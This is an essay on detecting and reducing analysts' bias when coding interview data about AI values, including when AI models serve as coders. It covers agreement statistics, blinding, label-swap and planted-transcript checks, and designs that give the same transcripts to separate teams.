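*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Three models with that correlation count as 3 / (1 + 0.77 × 2), or about 1.2, independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1.3. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people count as about 2.1 independent forecasters.

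All these questions had correct answers, and models may err less similarly when they label opinions. But in Liu's results, the models agreed with one another more than with people, and 32% of the labels that people assigned came from no model. A team that used only models would have missed those readings.

Running two copies of one model gives even less protection. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two coders based on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, label texts from education, law, sociology and medicine, then debate their disagreements. The coders' chance-corrected agreement exceeded 0.85 for every label, but their accuracy ranged from 0.31 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Coding after the debates was more accurate where the two had resolved fewer of their disagreements, so a team that judged them by how often they reached consensus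 would have been misled. Kim and Mitchell suggest that arguing over borderline cases clarified the codes.

### Recording and reporting disagreement

The simplest safeguard is to save every coder's labels before anyone discusses them, and to publish them where privacy allows. Readers can then see the 54% agreement before discussion as well as the 96% after it. Halpin recommends comparing labels without names, so that nobody knows which are the senior researcher's. Halpin also recommends logging each disagreement and how the team resolved it. Coders can also return to difficult cases after a break, when they may be less inclined to settle them by bargaining.

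Coders should also have an "unclear" label. With it, the team in the example could report that 40 passages favour autonomy, 40 favour protection and 20 could favour either. The autonomy share would be between 40% and 60%, which is less tidy than a single figure but doesn't depend on anyone's guess. AI models can help find ambiguous passages. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of interviews with mathematics teachers, researchers had a model code the same material repeatedly and used changes in its answers to identify decisions for human review. This method will miss any ambiguous passage that the model always codes the same way.

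Researchers should report agreement separately for each category, because an average can hide low agreement on the categories that matter. In Liu's study, agreement between people and models was 0.63 for grading and 0.03 for teachers' professional development needs. Researchers should also report the direction in which coders differed. If one coder found "protection" in 30 passages and the other in 50, readers need to know that, even if the overall kappa looks acceptable.

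The order in which people and models code the data also matters. For *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant*, Puranik, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 qualitative researchers, most of whom preferred to code without AI. They were open to having a model suggest codes for them to accept or reject, but many disliked the idea of a model checking their finished work, which they felt would undermine their ownership of it. Having the model check afterward is nevertheless better for detecting bias, because the team can compare two separate readings. A coder who sees the model's suggestions first may adopt its reading, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's coder suspected she had with "obedience".

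Finally, teams should recruit coders who disagree about the question being studied. Before anyone reads a transcript, each candidate can answer the study's questions, and the team can choose two who lean towards autonomy and two who lean towards protection. Each side needs two coders because a difference between two individuals might be merely personal. If coders on the same side agree with a kappa of 0.8 but coders on opposite sides reach only 0.6, their prior views are probably affecting the labels, and the gap between the two sides' estimates shows by how much. Both sides should also review the codebook before coding starts, since coders who disagree about AI can still apply the same slanted definition consistently.

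## Checks a team can run on itself

Some teams can't find coders who disagree about the research question. A company's researchers may all think alike about AI, and a doctoral student may have to code alone. They can still check their work against, for example, their own predictions, a plan they made before seeing the data, the same statement with a different name attached, or a transcript whose meaning they already know.

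### Recording hopes and predictions

Before reading any transcripts, each analyst can answer the study's main questions herself. For each important result, she can then write down the figure she expects from participants and the figure she would like. In the study of AI agents, she might expect 60% of participants to favour autonomy over protection but hope for 80%. She should save both figures somewhere that records the date and prevents later changes.

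If the team then reports 78%, readers can see that the result is much closer to what the analyst hoped for than to what she predicted, which gives them a reason to check how she coded the ambiguous passages. The figure may still reflect the participants' views accurately, so its closeness to her hope is not by itself evidence of bias.

Expectations might influence results even when nobody has a political stake in them. Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, compared decades of measurements of four physical quantities, including how long a neutron survives. New results tended to be closer to the previously published averages than to the values accepted today. Klein and Roodman acknowledge that physicists using the same flawed technique could have produced this pattern. But they explain that expectations could also produce it, if investigators stop looking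 for errors once their result is close to the accepted value.

Coders could easily recheck passages when a total surprises them but not when it pleases them. A team that has recorded its predictions can recheck a random sample of the results it expected as thoroughly as the ones that surprised it.

A record of researchers' prior views can reveal bias only when someone compares it with several analysts' results. In one project on immigration, the organisers asked researchers for their views before the analysis began. Borjas and Breznau (2026) later used those answers in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* to find a link between researchers' views and their results that the original analysis had missed. The record also helps readers judge a small team's findings. If all four analysts on a team hoped for the same answer, their agreement is weak evidence against shared bias.

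### Registering a plan for an exploratory study

To preregister a study, researchers publish a dated plan before they see the data. In an exploratory interview study, they can't list all their codes beforehand, because they ask open questions partly to hear things they had not thought of. They can settle the themes, the definitions that depend on participants' own words and some of the follow-up questions only once the interviews are under way.

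They can fix most of the decisions around the codes:

- who can take part, and when recruitment stops
- the main questions and the permitted follow-ups
- how to divide transcripts into passages
- who will code, and what they may know about each participant
- how coders will settle disagreements
- whether a person who raises an idea five times counts once or five times
- how much support an idea needs before it becomes a rule for the AI system

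The last two are aggregation rules, which a team could choose to suit its own preferences once it knows the totals. In the 2023 constitution project, for example, the researchers could have registered the number of opinion groups, the cut-off and the template for rewording statements before anyone voted.

A team can also register its codebook partway through a study. With 100 interviews, for example, it could pick 30 at random, explore them freely, then write and register a codebook. It would then code the other 70 and report percentages only from those. The percentages would be less precise, since they come from fewer people, but the team couldn't have shaped the categories around the answers it was counting. If coders find an important new idea in the other 70 interviews, they can report it as unplanned.

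Teams should also record how their plans change during a study. Keele University's *Reproducibility & replication* recommends that qualitative researchers publish dated versions of their protocol and keep a log of how and why their decisions changed. Readers can then tell which categories the team planned and which emerged during the analysis.

Registration limits the choices that one analyst or the whole team can make after seeing the results, but it does not correct a bias already in the plan. A team could register the question "How strictly should companies limit AI agents?", follow its plan exactly, and never learn how many participants wanted no limits.

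### Blind analysis

In a blind analysis, researchers hide part of the data from themselves until they have made their decisions about the analysis. The physicist Frank Dunnington used an early version in his measurement of the ratio between an electron's charge and its mass, published in 1932. To calculate the ratio, he needed the exact angle between the electron source and the detector. Klein and Roodman describe how he asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and avoided learning its true value until he had finished the measurement. Without the true angle, he could not tell whether a correction moved the result towards the value he expected. Particle physicists began to use blind analysis more widely from about 1990.

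The psychologist MacCoun and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Perlmutter (2015) called for more fields to adopt blind analysis. In their procedure, quoted in a commentary by the economist Garret Christensen, one investigator or a computer program alters the data or its labels, and the rest of the team does as much of the analysis as possible without knowing the real results. Before seeing those results, the team agrees that it is confident enough to publish them whatever they turn out to be. MacCoun and Perlmutter saw this as more flexible than preregistration, because researchers cannot anticipate every decision, and blinding lets them make the remaining ones without knowing how each affects the findings.

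A team studying values can hide each participant's politics, nationality or experimental group from the coders, and hide the totals from anyone still revising the codebook. If the study compares Democrats with Republicans, a program could randomly label them group 1 and group 2, so that analysts see the size of a gap without knowing which party wants more regulation. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that blinding needs at least two people, a data manager who hides the information and an analyst who works without it. A doctoral student could ask a colleague to spend an afternoon as data manager.

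Interviews are harder to blind than measurements. Klein and Roodman warn that none of the techniques they describe suits an analysis in which a person inspects each event. Interview coders work this way, since they read every passage. Someone who mentions her pastor or her union has given the coder a clue about her politics. The data manager can delete some clues, but sometimes a clue is central to what the participant is saying. The team can check how well the blinding worked by asking coders to guess each participant's group after they finish. If they are right 70% of the time when chance would give 50%, they had a good deal of information that the team meant to hide.

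Blinding prevents any bias that depends on knowing the hidden information, including one that all the coders share. To measure that bias, the team would need a second set of codes from people who could see the information. Blinding doesn't affect other biases, such as a coder's tendency to read every ambiguous remark as a call for autonomy, whoever is speaking.

There is little direct evidence on how much bias blinding removes, and MacCoun and Perlmutter themselves said that researchers should test it. *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* reports an experiment in which 120 teams analysed the same data after either preregistering their analysis or developing it on an altered version of the data (blinding). The teams that used blinding departed from their plans less often, and both methods took about the same time. This is a good reason to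 consider blinding, but a team can keep to its plan and still reach a biased result.

### Swapping the label

A team can measure how much a speaker's identity affects its coders by giving them the same statements under different names. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and removed the party names. They randomly attributed each statement to the Greens, one of two centrist parties, the radical-right Freedom Party or nobody. One coder might read "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", while another might read the same sentence attributed to the Freedom Party. Ten coders judged each statement's position on immigration as positive, negative, or neutral or unclear.

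Seeing the Greens' name instead of no party name made coders about 22 percentage points more likely to choose "positive". Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) reanalyzed the same data in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* and found that the Freedom Party's name made codes more negative. The centrist parties' names made no detectable difference.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers then gave the statements to four AI models, all now old, and found that even the centrist names changed the labels. With the same statistical method, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by about 46 points, roughly twice the effect on people. The effect on the models was 14 points under a simpler method that ignored differences between statements, so the exact size is uncertain. Most of the models were very consistent when they repeated the task (alpha above 0.8), so a team that checked only whether its AI coder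 gave the same answers twice would have missed this effect.

A team could run its own version with remarks from its participants. For example, it could take 400 short remarks, such as "Companies should answer for what their chatbots do", and randomly attribute half to Democrats and half to Republicans. A coder would then read each remark and decide whether the speaker wants government regulation.

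| Attributed to | Remarks | Coded as wanting regulation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat | 200 | 116 | 58% |
| A Republican | 200 | 92 | 46% |

The difference is 12 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of remarks. Here that is √(0.58 × 0.42/200 + 0.46 × 0.54/200), or about 0.05. The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from about 2 to 22 points. Chance alone probably didn't produce the difference, but the test is too small to show whether the effect is minor or serious.

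With an effect of 12 points, a coder who knew everyone's party would report that 58% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans wanted regulation, even if the two groups held identical views and made equally ambiguous remarks. In a sample with equal numbers from each party, the overall figure might still look normal, because the two errors could cancel out. The team should therefore include some remarks with no party attached, as the Austrian experiment did, to see which party's name changes the codes.

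The label swap can detect shared bias because it compares each coder with herself. If Democratic and Republican coders all made the same assumptions about the two parties, their kappa would be high, but the swap would still show the 12 points. If only the Democratic coders changed their codes, the effect would probably come from their prior views. The test cannot detect a bias that coders apply regardless of the label, such as treating any mention of accountability as a demand for regulation.

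A party label may help a coder work out what a speaker wants. The Austrian coders seemed to rely on party names mainly when a statement was ambiguous, and the Greens and the Freedom Party probably mean different things by an "objective" immigration policy. But using the label makes a comparison between groups circular, because the coder assumes that Republicans oppose regulation and the study then reports that they do. A team comparing groups should therefore hide the labels, and if it needs to know what one person meant, it should ask that person.

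The test also involves some deception, because coders have to believe the labels. The team can tell them beforehand that some details may be false without saying which, and it must keep the test codes out of the real results. The test is easier to run with AI coders. In Vallejo Vera and Driggers's study, each model labelled every statement under every name in separate sessions, which gives a more precise comparison than splitting the statements between names.

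### Swapping the conclusion

People also judge the same research differently depending on what it concludes. Abramowitz and colleagues (1975) sent psychologists one of two versions of a short report comparing the wellbeing of student activists and other students. The versions differed only in which group had better wellbeing. More liberal reviewers rated the report more publishable when it favored the activists. But the reviewers' politics made little difference when they judged the report against specific criteria for scientific quality.

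In *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977), 75 journal reviewers assessed versions of a paper that had the same methods but different results. They rated the methods lower when the results contradicted the leading hypothesis in their field.

A more recent experiment found that a study's political conclusion affected how researchers judged its method. In *Ideological biases in research evaluations?*, Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud (2022) asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate invented studies. One was a randomised trial of meetings between ethnic Norwegians and newly arrived refugees, as Finseraas explains in the talk *Ideologiske skjevheter i (trygde)forskningen?*. Some researchers read that the meetings made participants' attitudes more liberal, and others read that the meetings made them less liberal. Those who read the liberal conclusion rated the same design as better and more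 relevant. Reversing the conclusion of a study about robots in elderly care made no such difference.

Researchers can fairly suspect a study's methods when its result surprises them, and some of the Norwegian researchers may have known of earlier work in which contact between groups reduced prejudice. The robot study makes politics a more likely explanation, though people probably also had weaker expectations about robots. Abramowitz's result suggests that specific criteria help, which is a reason to ask coders "Does the speaker ask for a law?" instead of "Is the speaker in favour of regulation?" The Norwegian experiment suggests that specific criteria don't remove the problem, at least when the criterion is as broad as the quality of a design.

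A team can check its own report by writing a second version with the main finding reversed, giving each of six or so colleagues one version at random, and asking for every weakness in the method. That is too few people for a statistical test, but colleagues who find the reversed result unwelcome may raise objections the team might not otherwise have heard. If they say that the sample was unrepresentative or a code was vague, the same objections apply to the real report, because the method is the same.

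### Planting transcripts with a known meaning

The label swap reveals only bias that depends on the label. To find bias that affects every transcript in the same way, a team needs transcripts for which it already knows the right answer. It can write these, mix them in with the real ones and check whether analysts recover the intended meaning. For these transcripts, the team knows what participants hold, the one term in the equation for an analyst's result that it normally can't see. The difference between the analyst's result and the intended meaning is then made up of shared bias, the analyst's own bias and random error. If several analysts err in the same direction, they probably share a bias.

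Suppose a team plants 20 transcripts that favour autonomy and 20 that favour protection. The coders label 19 of the first group correctly but only 13 of the second, and read the other seven as favouring autonomy. They are right 80% of the time, which sounds acceptable, but nearly all their errors point the same way. If a share p of the real participants favour autonomy, these coders would report

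0.95p + 0.35(1 − p)

because they recognise 95% of autonomy transcripts and misread 35% of the others. If they report that 62% of real participants favour autonomy, solving for p gives 45%. The majority in the report would really be a minority.

That correction is rough because it depends on only 20 transcripts of each kind. If the coders' usual rate of misreading protection were 25% instead of 35%, the corrected share would be 53%, a majority again. A team would need a few hundred planted transcripts to correct a close result with any confidence, although far fewer would be enough to detect a large bias.

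The closest evidence that such a check is worthwhile comes from tests of AI coders on texts that already have trusted labels. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six tasks, with four ways of writing the prompt. Some models labelled text as harmful too rarely, and others did so too often. All three rated strong political opinions as more neutral than they were. In a study of values, this would make participants seem more moderate than they are. The paper recommends measuring errors separately for each category, as in the example above, instead of relying on average accuracy or a better prompt.

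Whoever writes the planted material may share the analysts' bias, in which case the test won't reveal it. For example, a writer who thinks "safe" means free of offensive content will use the word that way. Colleagues who share her assumption will understand what she meant, and the team will pass the test while misreading participants who are worried about their data. Invented speakers also tend to be clearer than real ones, so coders who do well on planted transcripts may still do badly with people who hesitate, joke or change their minds.

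The team can reduce both problems by not writing the transcripts itself. It could recruit people who hold each view, interview them as usual, and then ask each of them privately which view they had expressed. Their answers serve as the answer key. These people will speak more naturally than invented ones, and their idea of what "safe" means does not come from the research team, although the team still chooses which views the key includes.

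### Positionality statements and reflexive diaries

Researchers can publish a positionality statement, which describes the parts of their background and outlook that may have affected the study. They can also keep a reflexive diary of their reactions and changes of mind as they work.

*Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI and values, includes such a statement. The researchers held workshops with 12 people who use chatbots as research assistants, and asked them about moments when a response had felt wrong and which values were at stake. In the statement, the researchers say they understand values mainly through academic work, which may limit their "sensitivity to more intuitive, experiential, or non-academic forms of value expression". They add that most of the team identify as White Europeans, and that this affects how they prioritise values such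 as reliability, privacy and safety.

The statement is more useful than a list of job titles because it names specific values and a blind spot. The reliability of research came up repeatedly as a value in the workshops, and a reader who has seen the statement will wonder whether the analysts noticed it because they care about it. But the participants also did research and were recruited through the team's academic networks, so they may well have talked about reliability a great deal. Two of the researchers grouped the material separately before discussing it, and publishing both groupings would let readers compare them.

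These practices inform readers, and they may also help the researchers, since an analyst who has to explain a label may notice that she assumed something the participant never said. But the people who use them worry about how well they work. *Reflexis* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that most human–computer interaction papers claiming to use reflexive thematic analysis did not adequately describe the researchers' positions. It also cites criticism that pressure from reviewers can lead to "performative" statements that reveal little about the research.

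Ye and colleagues built software that prompts analysts to reflect as they code, records how each code changes, and shows partners each other's backgrounds when they disagree. They tried it with 12 researchers working in pairs, who reflected in more detail and found their disagreements more productive. However, the study did not test whether their interpretations became more accurate or depended less on their prior views.

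A researcher's disclosure statement can include only what she knows about herself. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, showed 2,425 economists 15 statements by prominent economists and randomly varied the name attached to each. Replacing a mainstream name with a less mainstream one reduced agreement by 7.3% on average, and removing the name reduced it by 11.3%. Yet 82% of the economists said that people should judge a statement only by its content. They may have been sincere, but a reader who relied on their account would have expected the names to have no effect. Because removing the name reduced agreement more than replacing it did, some of the effect probably came from respect for famous names rather than from ideology.

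Disclosure therefore informs readers, but none of these studies shows that it reduces bias. It would do more if analysts wrote statements that someone could check, rather than general ones like "I am a liberal academic", which predict very little. For example, an analyst could write, "I want AI agents to defer to their users, so I may read 'it's my money' as a demand for autonomy." The team could then use that statement to choose passages for a label swap or transcripts to plant.

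A diary can provide similar evidence if the analyst dates each entry and records every label she changes. Suppose she changes 30 labels during a study, and 24 of the changes move the result towards the figure she had hoped for. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided in her favour would occur less than once in 1,000 studies. But she might have been correcting a codebook that leaned the other way at first, so an outsider should judge the 30 passages without knowing which labels came first, as with disagreements between coders.

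## Giving the same transcripts to separate teams

A team that runs all these checks still decides alone which themes matter and how to turn them into rules. To find out whether others would make the same decisions, researchers can give the transcripts to separate teams and have each analyse them from scratch. This is a harder test than inter-coder reliability because each team writes its own codebook, whereas coders usually share one.

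### Separate readings of the same material

In *The Place of Inter-Rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (1997), Armstrong, Gosling and colleagues had six researchers independently analyse one focus group transcript. Lakens reports that the six agreed closely on the basic themes but interpreted and organised them differently. Armstrong and colleagues took this as a sign that qualitative research is inherently subjective.

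Frost, Holt and colleagues (2011) got a similar result in *Collective findings, individual interpretations*. Four analysts each used a different method to study the same interview about becoming a mother for the second time. One studied how the mother told her story, for example, and another studied how her language reflected social power. They shared some key findings but interpreted them differently. Because each analyst used a different method, the study can't show whether the analysts or the methods caused the differences. Researchers who combine methods in this way often welcome such differences. *Analytical Pluralism in Qualitative Research* (Clarke, Willis and colleagues, 2015) says one possible benefit is that one method's strengths can offset another's limitations. But four interpretations are less useful to a developer who needs a single rule.

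In a much larger project that kept the method the same, *Different Researchers, Different Results?*, Ortloff, Fassl and colleagues (2023) had 65 students and seven researchers analyse what people think about computer security advice. Some of them worked on interviews about why good advice can be unrealistic and what makes people trust it. Most student groups were pairs, and each group received one of three sets of six interviews. The partners coded two interviews alone, merged their codebooks, coded the other four and drew a map of the most important concepts. Three pairs of researchers did the same, one pair with all 18 interviews.

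The 16 finished maps mostly contained the same main concepts, which were realism, effectiveness and trust. Ortloff and colleagues counted 27 narrower concepts under these, but only a few appeared in most of the maps. In every group but one, some of the final concepts came from neither partner's first codebook. On average, these made up 35% of the final concepts in those groups. Ortloff and colleagues see this as a benefit of working together, but the first codebooks covered only two interviews, so some of the new concepts may have come from the other four. Partners also didn't always contribute equally. In three groups, one partner's first codebook supplied no concept of its own to the final map.

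Two of the researcher pairs happened to read the same six interviews, so they offer the cleanest comparison in the study. One pair worked at a different institution from everyone else and saw knowledge as socially constructed, while the other leaned towards the view that research describes an objective reality. The outside pair added a main concept that no other group had, the process by which people come to adopt security advice over time. Its two members also had the second-highest agreement of all the groups on the interviews they coded after merging their codebooks. That figure alone would not have revealed that every other group had organised the subject differently. With only one such pair, however, we can't tell whether institution, philosophy or chance made the difference.

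Short survey answers produced more similar results. The median kappa was 0.70, compared with 0.41 for the interviews, and nearly all the student groups found the same five broad types of advice. But of 71 specific pieces of advice, only 15 appeared in at least ten of the 16 codebooks that Ortloff and colleagues compared. Some of this variation arose because the groups had received different sets of answers, and some advice didn't occur in every set.

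Makel, Caroleo and colleagues (2025) reported more agreement between two teams that separately analysed written answers from 1,488 education researchers. The answers were about questionable research practices, such as trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, and open practices, such as preregistration. The teams used different approaches, but all their major categories were similar or related. Makel and colleagues saw this as a sign that the findings were robust, but limited the claim to teams "with similar positionality", meaning similar backgrounds and outlooks.

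### When packaging changes the rule

Lakens disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues about what their study shows. He considers the clear agreement on themes the important result and the differences in packaging largely irrelevant. Some of the six researchers summarised at a high level and others in detail, so the detailed summaries included things the others left out. He thinks better instructions about the level of detail would remove much of the difference.

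Ortloff's results partly support him. Most of the student maps included concrete security advice, and none of the researchers' maps did. In the survey task, nobody had told the students how detailed their codes should be, and their codebooks varied widely in length. Clearer instructions would probably have made the results more alike, but they might not have removed the outside pair's extra concept, since that pair had the same instructions as everyone else.

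Whether packaging matters also depends on what the study is for. A report on security advice can say that effort and trust both affect what people do, and leave readers to weigh them. A constitution for an AI model has to specify what the model should do when two values conflict, and the model then applies that decision to every user.

Imagine that a participant in a study of AI agents says this:

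"My dad's memory is going, but he still does his own banking. If the assistant saw him sending thousands to a stranger, I'd want someone to know. I wouldn't want it treating him like a child, though."

Two teams both label the passage "protecting vulnerable people" and "dignity". One team thinks the speaker is asking for someone to know, and takes the last sentence to be about tone. Under its draft rule, if the user seems confused, the agent holds an unusually large payment, alerts a relative and explains this politely. The other team thinks going behind the father's back would treat him like a child. Under its rule, the agent warns him clearly, makes the payment if he confirms it, and contacts a relative only if he agreed beforehand.

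The teams' labels all match, so their counts for both themes would be identical. But when the father confirms the payment, one agent sends the money and the other holds it. The passage fits both rules, so each team's prior views on protection and autonomy could easily decide which rule it writes.

In OpenAI's 2025 survey, the researcher made a proposal about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated method did not. A comparison of themes could also have missed this difference, because both might have produced the theme that participants cared about users' safety.

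### What agreement between teams can prove

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, describes agreement between its three coding teams as "one of the stronger forms of evidence available" in work of this kind. It gives more weight to themes that all three teams identified than to those found in only one team's data, which suggests that the teams had at least partly different interviews. If so, their agreement is good evidence that a theme recurs among interviewees, but a weaker test of whether the analysts' own views shaped the results. The researchers also used an AI model to help summarise the material, which may have made the teams' results look more alike.

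Even when teams read identical transcripts, they can agree on a theme because participants expressed it or because the teams brought the same assumption with them. How far agreement should change a reader's mind depends on how likely it was in each case:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agree if participants expressed it) / P(agree if it came from an assumption)

Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that participants expressed a theme and that the theme came from the researchers' assumptions. Teams with similar outlooks probably share assumptions, so they might agree 90% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. Their agreement would raise the probability that participants expressed the theme only from 50% to 53%. Teams with opposed outlooks might agree 80% of the time in the first case but only 30% in the second, so their agreement would raise the probability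 to 73%. Some doubt would remain because people who disagree about AI can still share other assumptions.

Makel's teams were similar by their own account, and most of Ortloff's students chose their own partners from the same course. Neither project selected teams for opposing views on its subject, so the teams' agreement is weak evidence of what teams with opposing views would have found.

Teams can also agree because the themes were already in the research question. According to Ortloff and colleagues' *Supplemental Material*, the organisers told the groups working on interviews to code with respect to two research questions, and suggested organising the broadest categories around them. The questions were why some advice is effective but not realistic, and what makes people trust it. The three concepts that most groups had in common were effectiveness, realism and trust. Ortloff and colleagues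 counted a concept even when a group had taken it directly from the interview guide, and they describe the similarity they found as an upper limit.

If a study asks people how an AI agent should balance autonomy and safety, separate teams will agree on the importance of autonomy and safety. Researchers can test for this by giving a few outsiders the interview questions without the transcripts and asking which themes they expect. If the outsiders list a theme, the teams' agreement on it is weak evidence about the participants.

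The people who judge the similarity may have prior views too. Makel had argued in 2022 that replication is relevant to qualitative research, a position that *Is replication possible in qualitative research?* questions. That gave the project team a reason to welcome agreement, and many pairs of categories could count as "similar or related". In Ortloff's study, the two researchers who compared the interview maps had drawn one of them. They waited six months before comparing them, but acknowledged that they may still have unconsciously used their own work as a reference point.

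### A design for studies of AI values

A better test would measure people's views first and use them to form teams. Candidates could rate what an AI agent should do in ten situations like the father's payment, on a scale from "always follow the user" to "always intervene", and the organisers would form teams from people near each end. Each team's members should lean the same way, because a mixed team might settle its differences privately and hide the disagreement the study is meant to measure. As with coders, each side needs at least two teams, and the two sides should have similar experience and training. Otherwise, the organisers would face the same problem as with Ortloff's outside pair, whose philosophy and institution both differed from the others'.

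Every team should receive the same complete transcripts, neutrally worded research question, method and amount of time. The organisers can follow Lakens's advice by specifying the level of detail, for instance 8 to 15 themes, each with a one-sentence definition and three quotations. They should not supply a codebook, and the teams should have no contact until all have submitted their work. If the teams use AI models, each team on a side should use a different model, so that they don't all share one model's bias. Both sides should use the same set of models.

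Before reading anything, each team would draft the rules it would choose for the agent itself. Afterwards, it would deliver three things:

- its themes, with definitions and quotations
- the number of participants who expressed each theme, with a list of who they were
- draft rules that name a situation and an action, with the passages that support each rule and any that count against it

The lists of participants matter because teams can report the same total but count different people. Two teams might each report that 30 out of 100 people care about dignity but have only 15 of those people in common. Counting people rather than passages also means the teams don't have to agree on where each passage begins and ends.

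Someone outside the teams should put all the themes in the same format and remove the teams' names. Two judges with opposed views would then separately decide which themes match. The organisers can add a few themes from an unrelated study as decoys. If the judges match many of these to the teams' themes, their standard is too loose.

The rules need a different comparison, because two rules can sound alike and lead to different behaviour. The organisers could write 200 new situations and have people or AI models apply each team's rules to them without knowing whose they are. The results might look like this, where each figure is the average share of situations in which two teams' rules led to different actions:

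| Teams compared | Rules drafted before reading | Rules drafted after reading |
|---|---|---|
| On the same side | 15% | 12% |
| On opposite sides | 40% | 30% |

Before reading the transcripts, teams on opposite sides differed 25 percentage points more often than teams on the same side. After reading, the gap was 18 points. The participants' words therefore brought the sides somewhat closer together, but the rules still depend a good deal on who writes them. If the gap had stayed at 25 points, a sceptic could reasonably say that the teams had written down their own opinions and found quotations to support them.

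Four teams are enough to find out which rules are in dispute, but the organisers need about eight to show that prior views are linked to the dispute. Four teams can form two pairs in only three ways, so the division by prior view would produce the largest gap by chance one time in three. Eight teams can form two groups of four in 35 ways, so the same result would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

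The organisers can also find out at which stage the teams start to disagree by asking each team to draft rules a second time, using only the themes and quotations from a team on the other side. If a team writes much the same rules as before, the disagreement probably arises when teams turn themes into rules. If its rules move towards the other side's, the teams probably differed in what they noticed in the transcripts.

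When opposed teams write rules that lead to the same action, a developer can be more confident in that action. When their rules conflict, the organisers can take the specific situation back to the participants and ask, for example, whether the agent should send the father's money once he has confirmed the payment. Averaging the two rules would usually be meaningless, because the agent must either send the payment or not.

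Eight teams are expensive, so researchers should use them where interpretation matters most. Ortloff and colleagues recommend having one person code simple answers once several people have written the codebook, and having more people code complex interviews. But short answers about values can be less simple than they look. For example, "truthfulness" had different meanings in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study.

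### Privacy and consent

Separate teams can analyse transcripts only if participants have agreed to share them. Lakens asks all his interviewees for permission to share full transcripts, and many agree. He mostly interviews scientists, who tend to value openness, about subjects that are not very sensitive. But he once interviewed researchers who thought their research had no value. Many were still receiving funding for it and would not have wanted their views made public.

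People interviewed about AI may reveal a parent's dementia, a religious doubt or a conflict with an employer, so researchers should ask for consent before the interview and say that other teams, including some with different views about AI, may read the transcript. Those teams can sign a confidentiality agreement and work on a secure system that prevents copying, so the transcripts don't need to be made public.

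Participants who refuse to let their transcripts be shared may differ from the rest in ways that affect the result. For example, they are likely to include the people who care most about privacy, so the shared transcripts could make privacy look less important than it is. The original team can check for this by comparing how often each theme appears in the transcripts it shared and in those it kept back.

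Removing names and other identifying details protects participants but can remove meaning. If an editor cuts the father's memory loss from the passage about banking, the remark becomes a general complaint about fraud. The editor should mark each cut and say what kind of detail is missing, such as "a relative's health condition". The editor should not join one of the teams. Two of Ortloff's researchers had read all 18 interviews while anonymising them and decided they could no longer code a smaller set without bias.

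Ortloff and colleagues encourage researchers to share anonymous interview data, but warn that reviewers may reject a second analysis that finds nothing new. A developer that pays for separate analyses can avoid this problem by promising beforehand to publish all of them. Researchers without their own transcripts could try the design on the interviews with professionals that Anthropic released in 2025.

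## Many teams, one dataset: do prior views predict the results?

Studies that give the same data to separate teams have used numerical data more often than interview transcripts, and the numerical studies have usually involved many more teams. In a many-analysts project, the organisers choose a question and a dataset, and each team answers the question however it thinks best. The teams report their estimates in a common unit so the organisers can compare them. If the organisers also record the analysts' opinions before handing over the data, they can check whether teams with different opinions get different answers.

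In the best-known early example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates of the odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for lighter-skinned players, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant bias against darker-skinned players. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Analysts' prior beliefs did not readily explain the differences in their results.

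### How far apart teams end up

Teams also differ on subjects where nobody has an obvious political stake. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a project in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the data the same way, and their choices affected their conclusions. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found sizeable differences among 164 teams that tested hypotheses about financial markets. A wide spread of results therefore does not by itself show that the analysts' opinions influenced them.

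Much of the variation comes from routine decisions. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues, 2025) had 146 teams estimate the effect of an immigration policy on employment three times. The first time, the teams had few constraints, and the middle half of their estimates covered a range of 3.1 percentage points. When the organisers specified the research design, the range grew to 4.0 points, largely because teams didn't follow the instructions exactly. When the organisers also cleaned the data, the range fell to 2.4 points.

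Some differences between teams' results are mistakes. In *The Reliability of Replications* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2025), 85 teams tried to reproduce the published numbers of a study on immigration, a task with a known right answer. Teams that had the original code got a result with the same sign and on the same side of the significance threshold 95.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for teams that had only a written description. Teams with the code matched the numbers to two decimal places 76.9% of the time, and teams without it 48.1%. Such errors add random variation to the results, which makes any effect of prior views harder to detect.

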